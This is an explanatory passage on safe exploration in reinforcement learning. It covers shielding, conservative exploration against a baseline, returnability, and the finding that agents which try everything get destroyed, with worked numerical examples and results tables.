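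Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contains 400, 12 and 250 examples of them, respectively. If the threshold is 50 examples, the second action has too few, so it keeps its probability of 0.3. The other 0.7 goes to whichever of the first and third actions has the higher estimated value. According to *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the formal guarantee requires a substantial amount of data for each state and action.

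According to the same page, the designer can estimate the old policy from the data if nobody knows it exactly. This can be harmful when the danger is in the total. Suppose a careful operator probes exactly three times in every episode. The policy estimated from the records probes with probability 0.3 at each step, which cracks the part in about 35% of episodes.

Other methods make one decision about the whole policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learned policy abstain where its choice is uncertain, uses the baseline policy there, and adopts the combined policy only if a lower bound shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the rate of wrongly adopting a policy was at most 5%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same rule to sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the best,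 using more than one sample only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive.

All these bounds concern the expected return, which can rise while bankruptcy becomes more common. Suppose the old policy always earns 100. A new policy that earns 150 in 70% of episodes and goes bankrupt with 0 in the rest averages 105, so it counts as an improvement. To guard against bankruptcy, the designer has to bound its probability directly.

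### How many clean episodes prove a policy safe?

Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence that a new policy ruins fewer than 1% of episodes. If its true risk were 1%, the probability of $n$ independent episodes without a ruin would be $0.99^n$. The designer needs this to be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so the test takes 299 episodes without a single ruin. For a bound of 0.1% it takes 2,995. If one ruin occurs and the designer wants to continue the test, a plan that tolerates one ruin has to run 473 episodes from the start to support the same 1% bound.

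The test can cause the harm it is meant to rule out. A policy with a risk of exactly 1% has a 95% chance of causing at least one ruin in 299 episodes, and causes about three on average. Even a policy with a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of causing a ruin during the test. This is acceptable in a simulator. Outside one, the test can also take too long, for example 299 years if each episode is a company's financial year.

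A learning agent also keeps changing its policy. Clean episodes under an old policy are weak evidence that the new one is safe, and an agent that updates after every episode never collects 299 episodes with the same policy.

The hand-over loop needs much less of this evidence. If the costs are observable and the bound on the backup's cost-to-go is right, no exploring policy can exceed the budget, so only the backup policy needs a track record. The backup policy doesn't change, and one that a firm has used for years may already have hundreds of clean episodes.

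### Saving up before taking risks

Conservative exploration spreads the budget over the whole of learning. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that the agent's accumulated performance never falls far below that of a baseline policy. For tasks with episodes, the condition after every episode $k$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \ge (1 - \alpha)\, k\, V^{\pi_b},$$

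where $V^{\pi_j}$ is the expected return of the policy in episode $j$, $V^{\pi_b}$ is that of the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the share that the designer is willing to lose.

Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and $\alpha$ is 10%. Each baseline episode then earns 10 more than the required 90. If a new policy could earn as little as 60, the agent must run the baseline three times before trying it, since $300 + 60 = 4 \times 90$. If the new policy could earn nothing, the agent must run the baseline nine times first.

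Garcelon and colleagues state their condition in terms of the expected rewards of the policies that the agent has chosen. They don't use the rewards that the agent actually received, because even the best policy can have bad luck, so no algorithm could guarantee such a condition. Averaging over everything that the learning algorithm might have done would remove the luck, but the agent sees only one run and can't estimate that average well.

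CUCRL2 keeps a set of models consistent with the data. It finds the policy that would be best under the most favourable model, then evaluates that policy under the least favourable one. If the safety condition would still hold, it runs the policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. Its regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, as it does without the safeguard.

One test of CUCRL2 used a warehouse that orders stock each month to meet random demand. The average reward per step was 0.565 for the baseline and 0.603 for the best policy, so following the baseline for all 70,000 steps would yield about 2,660 less reward than following the best policy. CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed in new policies as it built up reward beyond what the safety condition required, and eventually behaved like the unrestricted algorithm. It met the condition throughout for every setting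 of $\alpha$, while the unrestricted algorithm broke it for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps.

A warehouse can recover from a bad month but not from bankruptcy. The savings account lets returns from other episodes offset any loss, so nine ordinary years can make up for one bankruptcy. For tasks without episodes, the proof also assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover tasks where damage can be irreversible.

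*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) removes the savings account and requires the expected reward to be close to the baseline's in every episode. This is stricter, but the policy that averages 105 with 30% bankruptcies would still pass. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) checks the savings condition by reweighting the agent's past episodes. This avoids learning a model, but depends on the same kind of weights that made old data so hard to use above.

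### Getting back to the start

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an exploring policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy can bring it back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, such as 80%. For example, a helicopter pilot who is still learning stays low enough to land at any time, and a skier avoids a valley without a lift. This definition requires no cost function or baseline.

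To explore safely, the agent has to know the way back. Suppose it is in a valley with an exit on one side and a trap on the other, and it thinks the exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A way back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of getting home whichever side it tries.

Finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. They work with the average of the possible models and subtract a correction wherever the agent is uncertain which model is right. If the agent thinks a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable, the correction is 0.5. If it knows that climbing the slope works half the time, the correction is 0. The algorithm first finds the best policy for getting back under these corrections, then the best exploring policy that keeps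 getting back likely enough, and repeats both after every step. It explored simulated grids of up to 50 by 100 squares and did better than ordinary exploration on a model of Martian terrain, where an agent that ignores safety can get stuck early.

They also argue that safety is a property of policies, not of states. In their counterexample, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they return to it. If each visit to a ledge has a 5% chance of a fall, four visits leave the agent safe with probability 81%, which meets an 80% requirement, but a fifth visit lowers that probability to 77%.

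Returning to a state doesn't undo the cost accumulated on the way. On the test bench the agent is always in its starting state, so every policy is returnable, including one that probes ten times. A robot can likewise return to its base with worn-out joints. Adding the accumulated cost to the state doesn't help by itself. That cost never falls, so the agent could never return to its exact starting state after a probe, and the returnability rule would forbid all probing. The designer needs the agent to be able to return to any state in which it is home and within its budget, which is the condition that the hand-over loop checks.

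### Agents that try everything

Each of these designs leaves some possibilities untested. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that tests every possibility can't stay safe in a dangerous world. The proof covers a single endless run without resets. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best available from wherever it is.

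They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or eventually moves out of its reach. Out of reach means that, for any fixed positive probability, the agent eventually has no more recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with at least that probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is therefore either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-perfect rewards forever.

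The proof shows that an agent guaranteed to be optimal in every possible environment must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it stopped trying one sequence after a hundred attempts. One possible environment is identical to the real one so far but gives perfect rewards forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. The agent wouldn't be optimal there unless it made that attempt. If each attempt has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent, endless attempts will eventually destroy it.

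An agent can reasonably decline to make this promise. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 1 from some unknown time onwards, or possibly never. Trying the second action once at the start, and returning to the first if it fails, is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the second action will never give a reward is at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent does better to stop exploring.

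Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and otherwise uses its own judgement. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to 0. In a simple environment with traps, it outperformed both its mentor and agents designed to be asymptotically optimal. The mentor needn't be skilled, but it must not cause the disaster itself. On the test bench, the mentor would have to never make four probes in an episode, and Mentee would have to be able to learn that limit, because the actions it chooses itself still need a budget.

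### How much reward do the safeguards lose?

If safe agents have to leave things untried, one may object that the safeguards stop learning where it matters. The measurements show losses from almost nothing to most of the reward. In the recovery-based shielding experiments, the shielded agent was safe in every test at the end of training. The table compares its average return with those of two methods that limit only the average cost:

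| Task | Shielded: return | CPO: return | CPO: safe | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 30.7 | 152.0 | 98% | 171.0 | 81% |
| Drive a weak car up a mountain | 91.3 | −30.4 | 99.5% | 73.2 | 88% |
| Reach a target past an obstacle (second layout) | 22.9 | 15.3 | 94% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Drive on a road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.9 | 97% | 22.9 | 0% |
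| Hop forwards on one leg | 1,000 | 1,005 | 98% | 624 | 0% |

On the pole task, the shielded agent's return was about 80% lower than CPO's. Two other shielding methods, which had access to the exact dynamics, also scored far below CPO, with returns of 43.2 and 65.1. The backup policy probably lowered the shielded agent's return because it brings the cart to a standstill, while the reward is for moving. On the mountain and road tasks, the shielded agent lost no return. The comparison is uneven because the shielded agent starts with a backup policy and a known safe set, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian don't have.

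The hopping robot's result supports the objection even though its score looks fine. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but never hopped. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the small set of states in which their backup policy can keep the robot safe.

A better backup policy can therefore recover lost reward. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Training Backup Control Barrier Functions with Zero Training-Time Safety Violations*, use reinforcement learning to train an additional backup policy, which enlarges the region that the agent can safely explore. On an inverted pendulum, the agent explored more of the state space and performed better, with no violations during training. The race car agent of Wendl and colleagues also doubled the reward of its prior policy while under a safeguard.

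A budget that is too small causes a loss that no backup policy can repair. On the test bench, the hand-over loop blocks only episodes with more than three probes. If the next batch of parts can survive six loads, the agent will never find out, because its budget stops it after three. A mechanic can load one part until it cracks, then raise the budget for the others. Sacrificing a bearing costs little, but a doctor can't set a drug's limit this way.
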